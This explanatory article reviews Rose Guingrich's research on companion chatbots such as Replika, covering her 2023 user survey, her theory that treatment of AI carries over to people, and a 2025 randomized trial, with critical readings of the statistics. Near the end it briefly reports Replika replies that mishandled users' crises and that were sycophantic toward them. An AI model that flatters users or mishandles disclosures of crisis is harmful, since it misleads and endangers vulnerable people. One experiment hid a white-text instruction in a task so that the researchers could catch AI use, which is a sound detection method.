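# Rose Guingrich on AI companions and how people attribute minds to chatbots

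## Guingrich's question and the 2023 survey of Replika users

Rose E. Guingrich is a psychology researcher at Princeton University who studies how seeing a mind in a chatbot affects people, and whether it changes how they treat one another. She holds a joint Ph.D. in psychology and social policy from Princeton and was a fellow of the US National Science Foundation. She wrote her studies of chatbots with Michael Graziano, a Princeton neuroscientist known for a theory of consciousness. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) lists her as a postdoctoral research associate for 2026-27. She works there with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on building "prosocial" AI systems. Psychologists use "prosocial" to describe behavior that benefits others.

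In an interview, All Tech Is Human's *Meet our Princeton University Graduate Fellows*, Guingrich traces her interest to 2019, before ChatGPT. As an undergraduate that year, she took a course on transhumanism and AI and began to wonder how humanlike machines would affect people's idea of a person. When she started her doctorate, nobody else in her department was studying the psychology of human-AI interaction. In a podcast episode, PRISM's *AI Companions*, she explained that she prioritizes the consequences of people perceiving consciousness in AI, since they can and do perceive it whether or not AI is conscious. She does not try to settle whether any AI is conscious.

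### Companion chatbots and the minds people see in them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product for friendship, support or romance. One of the best known is Replika, run by the company Luka. Users name their character, shape its avatar and talk to it by text or voice. They can also choose the type of relationship, though some types, such as partner or spouse, are only for paying customers, according to Scientific American. The app came out in 2017 and grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Users can become strongly attached to it. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) recounts that Luka removed erotic content from the app in 2023, after Italy imposed sanctions over the risk of children seeing it, and that for some users the change in their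 chatbot felt like a real breakup.

Mind attribution means judging that something has mental states, whether or not it has them. Psychologists usually divide it into experience, the capacity to feel, and agency, the capacity to decide and act. People may attribute more of one than the other, and most credit a newborn baby with plenty of experience but very little agency. Anthropomorphism is the broader habit of attributing human traits of any kind to something non-human.

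People do not need to believe in a machine's mind to treat it socially. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a very simple conversational program. From the 1990s, Clifford Nass and other researchers showed in experiments that slight cues lead people to automatically apply human social rules to computers, even though they know computers are not human. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) traces later research on human-machine relationships back to this finding, known as "computers are social actors". The finding leaves open whether seeing a mind in the machine adds anything to this automatic response, and Guingrich studies that question.

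Graziano's theory gives a reason to study the attribution for its own sake. In his 2013 book *Consciousness and the Social Brain*, he argues that consciousness is something people attribute to themselves as well as to others. On his account, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, describes itself as aware based on that model, and uses much the same machinery to attribute awareness to other people. People may then find it easier to understand and bond with someone to whom they attribute a consciousness like their own. Researchers dispute the theory, but Guingrich's empirical question does not depend on it, because a psychologist can compare people's ratings of a chatbot's mind with their social lives under any theory of consciousness.

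### The survey

The survey tested two opposite expectations. People might find a chatbot more disturbing and harmful the more conscious and humanlike it seems, because it threatens human roles or because of the "uncanny valley", the unease people report when something looks almost but not quite human. Or they might find it more helpful, because a humanlike partner makes conversation better.

Guingrich and Graziano collected their data in January and February 2023, posted a preprint that November, and later published the work in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*. They recruited 82 regular Replika users through the app's Reddit forum and 135 non-users from the US and UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Men made up 70% of the users, while women slightly outnumbered men among the non-users. The non-users read a description of Replika, looked at images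 of its interface, and answered the same questions as the users while imagining that they used it.

Participants answered the questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and Guingrich and Graziano averaged groups of answers into five indices. The social health index averages three ratings of how much the relationship with the chatbot had harmed or helped the person's social interactions, relationships with family and friends, and self-esteem. The other four indices measure how much experience, consciousness, agency and human likeness people saw in the chatbot.

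| Mean rating, 1 to 7 | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on social interactions (7 = very helpful) | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Effect on family and friends (7 = very helpful) | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Effect on self-esteem (7 = very helpful) | 5.57 | 4.15 |
| If the chatbot really had emotions (7 = very comfortable) | 5.46 | 3.05 |
| If it became a living being (7 = very good) | 5.69 | 2.78 |
| If I depended on it a lot (7 = very good) | 3.91 | 2.29 |
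| Human likeness of the chatbot | 4.33 | 2.99 |
| Consciousness | 4.00 | 3.01 |
| Experience | 3.60 | 1.96 |
| Agency | 3.61 | 3.91 |

Users rated the relationship as good for them on all three measures, and almost none reported harm. The gaps between users and non-users are far too large to be due to chance. But the most common answer among users was "neutral" for social interactions and for relationships with family and friends. Their highest score was for self-esteem, which is not a measure of relationships. Guingrich and Graziano describe the non-users as seeing chatbot relationships as harmful, which is a strong word for averages between 3.80 and 4.15 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

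The groups disagreed much more sharply about what the chatbot might become. Users most often said they would be "very comfortable" if their chatbot had real emotions and that it would be "very good" if it became a living being. Non-users most often chose the opposite end of the scale. Users' average answer about dependence was close to neutral, well below their rating of a Replika that was alive.

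The users also wrote about their relationships in their own words. 82% of their answers were purely positive and 5% purely negative. Among non-users, 25% of answers were purely positive and 30.5% purely negative, with the rest mixed or neutral. One user, who had complex post-traumatic stress disorder, wrote of Replika that "it made me a better communicator". Another wrote that the time spent caring for the chatbot had probably prevented two suicide attempts. A third was more ambivalent, writing that the chatbot brought back what human contact was like and that this made them sad. One non-user wrote: "They're not real relationships at all and shouldn't be sold as such."

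### Human likeness and reported benefit

The most important result for Guingrich's question is a correlation of 0.52 among users between the human likeness index and the social health index. A correlation coefficient (r) measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, from -1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Users who rated their chatbot one point higher on human likeness rated its benefit to their social health about half a point higher on average. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Here that share was 26% after a small statistical adjustment, so nearly three quarters of the variation in reported benefit was not associated with human likeness ratings.

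The more specific attributions had weaker links. Consciousness explained 18% of the variation (r = 0.44), experience 17% (r = 0.43) and agency 9% (r = 0.32). When Guingrich and Graziano put all four ratings into a single model, it explained 26%, no more than human likeness did alone. Removing human likeness cut the figure to 17%, while removing any one of the others made almost no difference. The survey therefore provides no evidence that seeing consciousness or feeling in a chatbot matters beyond finding it humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that human likeness may be the larger construct that contains the others, or may be easier to rate than hidden properties such as consciousness.

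I would not lean on the exact ranking.

The published F statistic for the human likeness correlation (21.93) fits a sample of about 60, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the 82 users left some items blank. With 60 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.52 runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, which includes all three of the weaker correlations.

The average user was neutral about whether Replika was conscious, with a mean rating of 4.00, the midpoint of the scale. The mean for experience was lower. Guingrich and Graziano write that people clearly do already attribute consciousness to AI, and some of their respondents did. But the correlation comes from comparing users who leaned towards seeing a mind in Replika with users who leaned away from it, not from a group of convinced believers.

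Non-users showed nearly the same pattern. Those who thought Replika more humanlike expected more benefit from it (r = 0.50, 24% of the variation), with smaller links for experience (10%), agency (9%) and consciousness (7%). Guingrich and Graziano take this pattern as evidence against the idea that people find humanlike AI threatening, and within each group it is. But the non-users' results also make the users' correlation harder to interpret. Non-users had no relationship with a chatbot to benefit from, so their correlation can only reflect attitudes and expectations. The users' correlation could largely reflect the same things, since someone who likes the technology may rate it highly on everything.

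### What the design can and cannot support

Guingrich and Graziano offer two explanations. People who readily see a chatbot as similar to themselves may get more out of talking to it. Or people with unmet social needs may see something human in the chatbot because they need to, and may also have the most to gain from it. Causation could also run the other way, with users coming to see Replika as more of a person because it has helped them. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and Guingrich and Graziano call their results "at best correlational".

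Recruitment is probably the bigger problem for the main finding. The survey sampled active members of a Replika forum, who liked the app enough to stay and talk about it. Anyone who felt worse and deleted it, or whose partner objected, had little chance of entering the sample. Longer use was associated with slightly higher reported benefit, accounting for 9% of the variation, but this would be expected whether the app helps more over time or dissatisfied users leave early. Guingrich and Graziano propose studying former users, some of whom may have quit because the chatbot had helped them and they no longer needed it.

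All the outcomes are also self-reported. Nobody counted the users' conversations with friends or asked their families. A person can believe that a chatbot has improved their friendships and be wrong, and the users couldn't know how their lives would have gone without it.

The comparison with non-users does not fill that gap, because it compares users' memories of an experience with non-users' guesses about it. Outsiders may react to companion chatbots quite differently from the people who use them. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had 628 people in the US and 3,646 across four countries read simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot. Readers liked and trusted the chatbot less when it behaved like a companion, for example by validating the user's feelings or claiming a relationship. The non-users surveyed in 2023 were also judging from outside, so their more negative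 forecasts are weak evidence of how using Replika would affect them.

The National Science Foundation supported the work, as did a grant from AE Studios, a technology company. Guingrich and Graziano disclose the grant and declare no competing interests. They also announced a randomized trial to examine causation, which they report in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

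### Newer surveys of existing users

A much larger survey had less positive results. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters that they or others have created. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages in all. Well-being was the average of six items covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

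Users who were more heavily involved with their chatbots reported higher well-being (β = 0.27, where β is the size of the link with other factors held constant), but those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (β = -0.48). The negative link also appeared when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from users' descriptions of the relationship (β = -0.32) or from the chats themselves (β = -0.27), so the wording of one question is unlikely to explain it. The link was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively and who disclosed a lot to them, but only when companionship was identified by the purpose users picked from a list.

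People often used chatbots for companionship even when that wasn't their main reason for using them. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51.0% described the relationship in words such as "friend" or "partner", and 92.9% of those who shared their chats had at least one companionship conversation.

Zhang and colleagues measured how people were doing, whereas Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether the chatbot had helped, so Zhang and colleagues' results do not refute the 2023 survey. Someone lonely can turn to a chatbot, feel somewhat better for it, and still be lonelier than most people. Many of the Character.AI users did describe emotional support and relief from loneliness, alongside overuse, dependence and withdrawal from other people. Zhang and colleagues also have data from only a single point in time, and they acknowledge that low well-being may lead people to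 seek companionship from chatbots. The headline of Stanford HAI's own notice about the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests a causal effect that this design cannot show.

Their data bear on Guingrich and Graziano's hope that people with few healthy relationships might benefit most. People with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. But companionship use did not weaken the link between a small network and low well-being, and a statistical test favored the conclusion that there was no meaningful weakening. If chatbots were making up for missing friends on a large scale, the link should have been at least slightly weaker among people who used them for companionship.

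Zhang and colleagues did not measure mind attribution, so the closest comparison is a survey by Manoli and colleagues of 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. Replika users attributed considerably more mind and sentience to their chatbot, and 27.7% of them believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 30 people from the two groups. Some were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities, which fits the neutral average in the 2023 survey.

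Sahandi and Banks looked more directly at whether people must attribute a mind to a chatbot to feel close to it. They reanalyzed a survey of 467 people in the US and UK who talk to AI for social purposes, three quarters of them with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and sorted them into five groups by the kind of relationship they described. The closest group, 6.5% of the sample, scored near the top of the 7-point scale for companionship but only 3.94 for the chatbot's capacity to feel. Average scores for capacity to feel tended to rise with closeness, from 1.13 in the most detached group, but none passed the midpoint. People evidently can have a close relationship with a chatbot while doubting that it feels anything. In Guingrich and Graziano's own data, a general impression of human likeness also correlated more strongly with the reported benefits than consciousness or experience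 did.

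## The 2024 theory: how treatment of AI may carry over to people

The 2023 survey left open whether the way users treat a chatbot affects the way they treat people. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (March 2024), Guingrich and Graziano argue that how people interact with AI changes how they treat other people, and that seeing a mind in the AI drives this "carry-over effect." *Frontiers in Psychology* published the paper as a "hypothesis and theory" article. It presents no new data and draws on other researchers' studies.

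The article is about "social actor AI", meaning humanlike AI that people talk to, such as chatbots, voice assistants and social robots. It argues that humanlike features lead people to attribute a mind to the AI, which activates the schema, or mental model, they use for human minds. According to this theory, people then rehearse under that schema whatever they do to the AI. When they next deal with a person, the same schema becomes active and they carry over the rehearsed behavior.

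All four steps take place in the user. A chatbot with no inner life would have the same effect as a conscious one if it made the same impression, so Guingrich and Graziano can leave open whether any AI is conscious. Comșa (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher writing in *AI and Consciousness*, makes a related case for studying perceived consciousness. Comșa argues that nobody can currently settle whether AI is conscious, because scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness even for humans, but that existing methods can show who sees consciousness in AI and how that affects them. Comșa cites a representative survey in which about 20% of US adults thought sentient AI already existed.

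### From humanlike features to a human schema

In 2020 Stein and colleagues showed 134 German speakers either Cleverbot, a text chatbot, or a humanoid robot with a computer-rendered woman's face. They told some participants that the system ran on a simple algorithm, and others that it ran on a complex one with empathy and emotions. Participants attributed more mind to the robot than to the chatbot under either description, so telling people that a machine is simple evidently does not remove the effect of a face.

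Many chatbots have no face, but their language is full of humanlike cues. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts such cues in ChatGPT's answers into 17 types, including expressions of sympathy and references to its own thinking. The study analyzed the text but not readers' reactions to it, so it cannot show whether a sympathetic phrase affects readers as much as a face does.

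People may also attribute a mind without saying so. In an online survey in 2019, Banks randomly assigned 469 people to one of four characters named Ray, three of them social AIs and one a human. Participants explained Ray's behavior in five classic tests of how people reason about others' beliefs and intentions, and trained raters checked the explanations for references to mental states. Participants were also asked directly whether Ray had a mind. In their explanations, they attributed mental states to the humanlike AIs, but these implicit attributions did not correlate with their direct answers.

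If an implicit impression is enough to activate the human schema, someone who denies that Replika is conscious could still show carry-over effects, and the direct questions in the 2023 survey would miss that impression. Allowing for implicit impressions also makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no link between stated beliefs and later behavior can always suppose that an unmeasured, implicit attribution affected the behavior.

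The second step builds on Graziano's idea that people understand others by attributing to them a consciousness like their own. Guingrich and Graziano describe dehumanization as applying this model only in part, leaving out some features of a human mind when thinking about another person. With AI, people may move between models. Doyle and Hodges (2023), in *Cues trigger depiction schemas for robots, as they do for human identities*, propose that people shift between schemas for a robot much as they shift between identity categories for other people.

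Guingrich and Graziano suggest that this shifting may explain the uncanny valley. A face activates the human schema, then something mechanical contradicts it, and going back and forth feels unpleasant. In experiments by Ciardo and colleagues, a robot's humanlike mistakes affected how people coordinated with it and included it socially, but only when the robot also looked human. Gray and Wegner gave 45 people a description of a supercomputer and found that they were more unnerved if it could feel than if it could only make decisions. Quadflieg and colleagues, by contrast, found that the more typically human people thought an agent's mind was, the less uneasy they felt. Guingrich and Graziano acknowledge the inconsistency and expect that familiarity may remove the unease.

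The closest thing to a test of schemas in the article is a 2019 experiment by Velez and colleagues with 184 people. Participants played a video game with a partner they believed was either a human or a computer, then took part in a money exchange with a stranger. Those who had a helpful partner they believed was human were more generous to the stranger, while those who believed their helpful partner was a computer expected less in return from the stranger and gave less.

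Guingrich and Graziano interpret this result in terms of whether schemas match. The human partner activated the schema that participants needed for the stranger, while the computer activated a different one. They expect modern AI to have an effect more like the human partner's. But Velez and colleagues manipulated what participants believed about their partner, not how conscious it seemed. A simpler explanation is that participants may have taken a kind human, but not a kind program, as evidence that people in this game are kind, which would produce the same result without any schema of consciousness.

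Schemas seem to transfer from one AI to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), users' perceptions of their own AI companion strongly predicted how they perceived an unfamiliar, generic chatbot over four weeks. For the theory to hold, schemas must also transfer from AI to people, which this finding does not show.

### From the chatbot to other people

Much of the article's evidence for the last step comes from families. For *He Is Just Like Me*, Garg and Sengupta (2020) interviewed 18 families who owned Google Home speakers and analyzed voice logs from 34 adults and 25 children. They reported that the aggressive tone of children's loud commands "often unintentionally seeps into children's conversations with friends and family". One parent described a son who shouted when he felt ignored: "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too."

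Children aged 5 to 7 attributed humanlike qualities to the speaker and became attached to it, while older children treated it as a machine. If Guingrich and Graziano's theory is right, the younger children should carry more of their tone over to people. Eighteen families are too few to test this, and there was no comparison group to show how much these children would have shouted anyway. The parent's explanation was that the boy had learned that shouting works, which he could have learned from any device that responds to shouting, whether or not he thought it had a mind.

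The article also cites a 2022 study by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, which found that Replika users' language became more like their chatbot's over time. This change was in how people talked to the chatbot, and it does not show that they began talking to their friends in the same way.

The theory involves imitation as well as rehearsal. Guingrich and Graziano draw on the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory that people learn social behavior by watching others, and suggest that an AI can serve as a model in this way. The two processes could work against each other when a user insults a polite assistant, because the user is practicing rudeness while watching politeness. Seeing a mind in an AI also may not make the AI more influential. Comșa cites a 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues in which people who attributed consciousness to an AI tended, if anything, to be less willing to follow its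 advice.

### Practice and relief

Guingrich and Graziano use the example of an angry user to illustrate two possible carry-over effects, practice and relief. The practice effect makes a person who treats AI a certain way more likely to treat people the same way, while the relief effect makes them less likely to.

In the relief version, the user rants at a chatbot and finds this satisfying because the chatbot responds intelligently. The user comes to rely on the chatbot for venting. With the anger gone, the user is less likely to lash out at people.

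In the practice version, the user insults the chatbot and it stays positive or neutral. Since nothing bad happens, the user does it again. Because the chatbot seems humanlike, the user tends not to distinguish it from people, and eventually starts lashing out at them too. Good habits could spread the same way. For example, someone who feels safe telling a chatbot about their feelings might become more open with friends.

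The weak point in the practice version is the move from chatbots to people. Friends react to insults, so a user who insults them quickly gets the feedback that the chatbot did not give. It is also doubtful how many users confuse chatbots with people. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) object to treating people who relate to AI socially as confused by default, and argue that many of them know what it is. The theory could still hold if schemas activate automatically even in people who know better, as Banks's results might suggest. But users would then have to treat chatbots and people alike out of habit while believing that they are different.

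People already punch pillows when they are angry, which harms no one. Luria and colleagues argued in 2020 that an object that reacts as if in pain would bring more relief than one that does nothing. One prototype is a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks a sharp tool into it and shakes harder with each additional tool, until the tools fall out. They also proposed a humanlike bust that reacts to thrown knives. Someone may well feel better after using such an object, but the claim that they will then treat people better needs evidence.

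The catharsis research that Guingrich and Graziano review goes against that claim. Venting aggression generally does not reduce later aggression and can increase it. Catharsis researchers think venting helps only if learning follows, as it does in therapy. In a 2021 study by Zhan and colleagues, neither writing down anger nor writing to the person who caused it made the anger go away.

Guingrich and Graziano infer that venting to a chatbot or bullying it "would only result in increased aggression toward other people", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Zhan and colleagues found that anger did not fall, not that aggression rose, and most of the catharsis research predates chatbots that can hold a conversation. A chatbot could respond to an outburst with the questions a therapist might ask, and so provide some of the learning that punching a pillow lacks. The article's more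 cautious conclusion, that there is little if any evidence that venting brings relief, is better supported. But its evidence that practice is the likelier effect is thin. Of the three studies it cites, two are about children and home assistants, and the third is the study of Replika users' language.

### A direct test and a rival theory

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) ran a more direct test in *How Human is AI?*. They recruited US supervisors online to work with ChatGPT on a public statement for a toy company and on an ethical dilemma, and randomly assigned them to praise ChatGPT for its answers, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral. Participants then replied, without AI's help, to a fictional subordinate who had forgotten a testing step in a product release. To catch anyone who used AI anyway, the researchers hid an instruction, in white text, to include the word "oblivious",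 and excluded the 19 replies that contained it.

In the remaining 151 emails, participants who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than those who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38) and were more hostile (2.08 against 1.21). If venting at ChatGPT brought relief, the participants who had blamed it should have gone easier on the subordinate, so the experiment counts against relief, at least over a few minutes.

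The finding partly fits the idea that treating AI a certain way is practice for treating people. Bernays and colleagues report significant differences only between blame and praise, so praising ChatGPT may have softened the emails without blame making them harsher. They report no significant effect of expressing anger, the emotion in Guingrich and Graziano's example. Their results also don't show that perceiving a mind in ChatGPT played a part, since blaming anything for a bad draft might have put people in the same mood.

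In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) found a different kind of carry-over, which does not depend on how people treat the AI. In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it (3.29 against 2.81 on a 7-point scale) and were more supportive of harsh measures for workers, such as replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms (3.04 against 2.64).

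Kim and McGill attribute this to assimilation. People who see more mind in a machine place it closer to humans, but still see it as less than fully human. Their idea of people in general then shifts towards the machine. In a second experiment, with 451 people, the dancing robot again led viewers to see less humanity in others. But the effect reversed when the robot was described as having X-ray and thermal vision, abilities that clearly set it apart from humans. In a third, with 651 people, reading about an AI therapy program that responded to emotions had the dehumanizing effect, but reading about a sophisticated medical diagnosis program did not.

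The shifts were small, and viewers rated the dancing robot's capacity for emotion at only 1.76 out of 7. But the pattern also appeared in a fourth experiment, where people chose a gift card they had a chance to win. The 280 participants first read an article describing AI as either good or bad at understanding emotions, then an account of harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses. Of those who read that AI was good at understanding emotions, 65% chose Amazon over Costco, compared with 52% of those who read that it was bad. The paper's *Methodological Details Appendix* describes another experiment in which people gave less to charity after seeing AI agents that looked more humanlike.

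If Guingrich and Graziano are right, a humanlike chatbot could do a lot of good as long as people treat it well. But if Kim and McGill are right, designing a chatbot to seem more emotional could lower people's regard for one another, even if they treat the chatbot kindly.

An experiment could separate these accounts by independently varying how much mind a chatbot seems to have and what participants do with it. Some would insult it, some would be kind to it, some would use it for a neutral task and some would only watch. Researchers would measure mind attribution both directly and implicitly, and then observe how participants treat a real person, both on the same day and after weeks of use. The accounts predict different results, compared with the neutral task:

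| Account | After insulting the chatbot | After being kind to it | If it seems to have more mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice through a human schema | People treated worse | People treated better | Both effects grow |
| Relief | People treated better | People treated worse | Both effects may grow |
| Habit or mood alone | People treated worse | People treated better | No difference |
| Assimilation | No added effect | No added effect | People treated worse, even by those who only watched |

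The last column matters most for Guingrich and Graziano's theory. If people treated others better or worse, that would show that behavior carries over, but only a difference between the effects of the high-mind and low-mind chatbots would show that perceived consciousness plays a role.

Longer trials of chatbots have measured other outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week randomized experiment with 981 people that tracked loneliness, dependence on AI and how much participants socialized, but not how they treated the people they met. In Guingrich and Graziano's own three-week trial, participants who anthropomorphized the chatbot more also reported a greater impact on their relationships, and Guingrich and Graziano use the idea of practice to interpret this result.

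## The 2025 randomized trial of daily Replika use

Guingrich and Graziano tested whether using Replika affects people's social lives by randomly assigning people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In October 2025 they published a one-page abstract in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The full paper is a preprint, which they last revised that month.

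### Design and measures

The researchers recruited 183 people aged 18 to 72 through Prolific. The chatbot group texted with Replika for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. They could talk about anything, but were asked not to share sensitive or identifying information. The control group spent the same amount of time playing the New York Times's Mini Crossword, Wordle and Connections. Both tasks involve typing words alone on a device, so a difference between the groups should come from the conversation rather than the screen time.

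Everyone filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and Guingrich interviewed each person over Zoom at the start and the end. Participants took time-stamped screenshots of every session, and Guingrich checked them all. The base pay was $110, with weekly bonuses for regular use. Both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers only the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey.

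The surveys measured loneliness with 20 statements such as "I lack companionship". They measured desire to connect with three questions about how much people wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", on a scale from 1 to 5. The anthropomorphism score was the average of ratings for experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness.

In the 2023 survey, "social health" was the users' own rating of what the chatbot had done for them. The trial instead measured it with an 18-item scale about a person's life and relationships, with items such as "I feel I belong in my community", none of which mention the chatbot. The trial also kept two of the three 2023 questions, under the name "perceived social impact". Participants rated how harmful (1) or helpful (7) their daily task had been for their social interactions and for their relationships with family and friends.

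Guingrich and Graziano used these two answers to measure both the size and the direction of the impact. For size, they averaged the answers' distances from the neutral midpoint, |x − 4|. Someone who answers 6 and 5 has distances of 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Someone who answers 2 and 3 also gets 1.5, although one thinks the chatbot helped and the other thinks it did harm. For direction, they averaged the raw answers, which gives 5.5 for the first person and 2.5 for the second.

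### Replika against word games

Three weeks of daily Replika use made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or perceived social impact compared with the games. When asked directly how Replika had affected their relationships, its users gave ratings that did not differ significantly from those the other group gave Wordle.

The groups differed only in their desire to connect. The chatbot group averaged 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 for the control group. The difference was not significant on day 1 or day 21. If Replika had been satisfying a need for company, its users should have wanted company less. Talking to it may have reminded them of company they lacked, or the games may have distracted the control group from that lack. But both groups averaged at or below "a little" on the scale, and Guingrich and Graziano mention no correction for the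 number of comparisons they made here, so I would treat the finding as tentative and worth testing further.

The trial found no other differences, but it could easily have missed small ones. By a standard calculation, two groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread), which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect. Large average effects on loneliness or social health are therefore unlikely, at least at this dose. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would have needed about 390 people in each group.

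The dose was also low. Ten minutes a day for 21 days adds up to three and a half hours, while the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. The participants had not gone looking for a companion. Most said they wanted little company, and about six in ten were married, dating or living with a partner. Many people who seek out Replika confide in it, but the trial's privacy instruction discouraged participants from doing so. The trial estimates what happens when a researcher pays ordinary adults to try Replika, so it can't show what happens to someone who downloads the app after a divorce and talks to it every night.

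### Who saw a mind in the chatbot

Most of the hypotheses were about differences among the Replika users. The table gives rank correlations (ρ), which compare people's order on two measures instead of their exact scores. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

| Correlation between | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness on day 1 and anthropomorphism | 0.03 | -0.04 |
| Desire to connect on day 1 and anthropomorphism | 0.40* | 0.07 |
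| Anthropomorphism and size of perceived impact | 0.52* | 0.33* |
| Anthropomorphism and direction of perceived impact, day 7 | 0.61* | 0.35* |
| The same, day 14 | 0.67* | 0.20 |
| The same, day 21 | 0.71* | 0.16 |

Contrary to the prediction, lonelier people did not see more of a mind in Replika, but people with a stronger desire to connect did. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people can be lonely without wanting company, since those who have been lonely for a long time sometimes stop seeking others out.

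Attitudes toward AI also predicted anthropomorphism, probably better than desire to connect did. Guingrich and Graziano searched 29 measures from day 1 for the combination that best predicted anthropomorphism. A conservative method selected six, which together accounted for 35% of the variation. Desire to connect had the smallest weight of the six (0.03). Positive personal feelings about robots had the largest (0.25), and the other four were also beliefs or attitudes about AI and robots. A more permissive method selected 20 predictors and accounted for 75%, but with 78 people a model that large will fit a lot of noise.

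Participants who anthropomorphized Replika more reported larger and more positive effects on their relationships. The abstract omits whether the effects were positive or negative. It begins with concerns that companion chatbots harm or replace human relationships and then reports "greater impacts", which a reader could easily take as evidence of harm.

However, anthropomorphism did not correlate with the social health scale. The people who anthropomorphized Replika most thought it had helped their relationships, but they were no more satisfied with those relationships than other participants. This is a problem for the 2023 survey, which relied only on users' own judgments. The test is also flawed, because Guingrich and Graziano had predicted greater changes in social health but correlated anthropomorphism with its level. Someone who improves from a low starting point can still end up below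 average.

### What the chat logs add

*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, covers 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 of the trial's Replika users. It sorts the chatbot's behavior into 16 categories and the users' into 28, and relates both to participants' reports of their well-being and how much they liked the chatbot.

Liking the chatbot did not correlate with well-being. Participants who treated the relationship as closer liked Replika more, but so did those who criticized themselves, voiced distress or kept returning to the same negative thoughts. A largely separate set of signs of distress correlated with worsening self-esteem, social health and loneliness. With 44 categories and 52 people, some of these correlations will be due to chance. Still, the general result fits the gap between perceived impact and social health in the main analysis.

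The logs also show that some participants disclosed crises to Replika, even though they were paid volunteers and the researchers had asked them to keep sensitive matters out of the chat. The thesis tests 32 of Replika's replies from those days against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The test reliably flagged bad replies to a crisis but was inconsistent about replies to ordinary distress, and it almost never flagged sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

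### Vulnerable users and continued use

Guingrich and Graziano expected vulnerable people to report larger impacts. They split the Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The groups did not differ significantly. With so few people, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference, and an average over 31 people is little evidence about the rare user who comes to serious harm.

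Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether participants continued using Replika or playing word games once the payments stopped. Among the Replika users, 22% did (14 of 65), compared with 62% of the word-game players (40 of 65). Four weeks after the trial, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing word games. They found no evidence that companion chatbots are more addictive than word games.

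That is fair, but Wordle is a high bar because it offers a new puzzle every day and takes only a few minutes. Continued use is also a poor measure of addiction. People can do a daily crossword for decades and stop without any trouble. Someone who gave up a chatbot may miss it badly, and may have quit because they were so attached to it.

### The mediation analysis

Guingrich and Graziano's main claim is that anthropomorphism connects the desire for company to the impact people report. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between two variables runs through a third.

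Replika users who scored one point higher on desire to connect scored 0.54 points higher on anthropomorphism, on average. Among users with the same desire to connect, each additional point of anthropomorphism was associated with a perceived impact 0.30 points larger in size. Multiplying these gives an indirect path of about 0.16 from desire to connect, through anthropomorphism, to perceived impact. The direct path was 0.13, for a total of 0.29. The indirect path is about 57% of the total, according to the paper, but its estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.33.

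Guingrich and Graziano call this "a possible core part of the mechanism". Elsewhere they claim more strongly that for a chatbot to have social impacts on people who want to connect, "they must perceive it as humanlike". Their figures don't support "must", because 43% of the total is not mediated by anthropomorphism.

A more serious problem is that the trial randomized who got Replika, but not the desire to connect or anthropomorphism. The mediation analysis compares Replika users with one another. As in the 2023 survey, participants also rated the chatbot's mind and its impact in the same questionnaires, so those who like the technology may have rated both highly. The multiplication in the mediation analysis would give the same result if this explained the link between the ratings.

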